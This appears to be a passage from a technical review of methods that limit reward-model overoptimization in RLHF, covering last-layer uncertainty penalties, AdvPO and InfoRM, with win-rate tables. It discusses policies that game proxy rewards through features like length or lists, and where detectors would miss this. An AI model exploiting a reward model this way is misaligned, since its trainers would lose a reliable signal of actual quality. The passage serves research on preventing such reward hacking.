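This is still a linear head, tilted against the direction in which the policy has moved from the reference responses. The total penalty on the average response is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), which also grows in proportion to the distance moved, so it could fail in the same way to prevent exploitation of a well-covered feature such as length.

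In experiments with a gold reward model, the uncertainty of a 7-billion-parameter proxy rose as its scores drifted from the gold scores during PPO. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked this gap less closely, particularly for summaries, and using five such models didn't fix this. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the smaller models learned the preferences less well.

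They then trained reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the resulting policies. The figures show wins and losses, and most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Anthropic dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty against PPO | 33.5% to 27.0% | 50% to 30% |
| Last-layer penalty against ensemble penalty | 39.5% to 31.0% | 64% to 26% |
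| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |

Much of AdvPO's large advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference responses, since its lead shrinks considerably when PPO gets them too. The comparison with ensembles used one larger model against three smaller ones with a similar total size. That is a fair test for a developer whose computing memory is limited, but it doesn't show that last-layer uncertainty works better than disagreement between models as capable as the larger one. The evaluation also didn't measure whether any particular feature, such as length, stayed within the training range.

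### Outliers in a compressed representation

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the representation from which the reward model computes its score. An encoder turns a response into the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and a small network scores a vector sampled from that distribution. Training rewards correct predictions of the preferred response and penalizes any departure of the Gaussian from a fixed standard one. Because the penalty discourages keeping information about the response, the model should drop whatever doesn't help to predict preferences.

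Miao and colleagues noticed that when a policy overoptimised this reward model, many of the policy's responses became outliers in the compressed representation. They didn't see such outliers in a standard reward model's representation. Their Cluster Separation Index measures how far the trained policy's responses have separated, and a developer can use it to choose settings or stop training early without a gold reward model.

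In simulations with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, the gold score eventually fell with a standard reward model but kept rising with InfoRM, whether the labels were clean or a quarter of them were flipped. With human preference data, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answers to Anthropic's helpfulness prompts in 49.0% of comparisons, and those of a policy trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty in 19.5%.

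InfoRM's compression should be better at discarding details that don't predict preferences than spurious features that do. If judges chose the longer answer more often than not, length helps predict their choices, so the training objective favors keeping it. The index can detect exploitation of a feature whether or not it was predictive in the data, provided the policy's responses have moved visibly away from the rest. It would still miss a policy that uses lists in every answer if each answer looks ordinary on its own.
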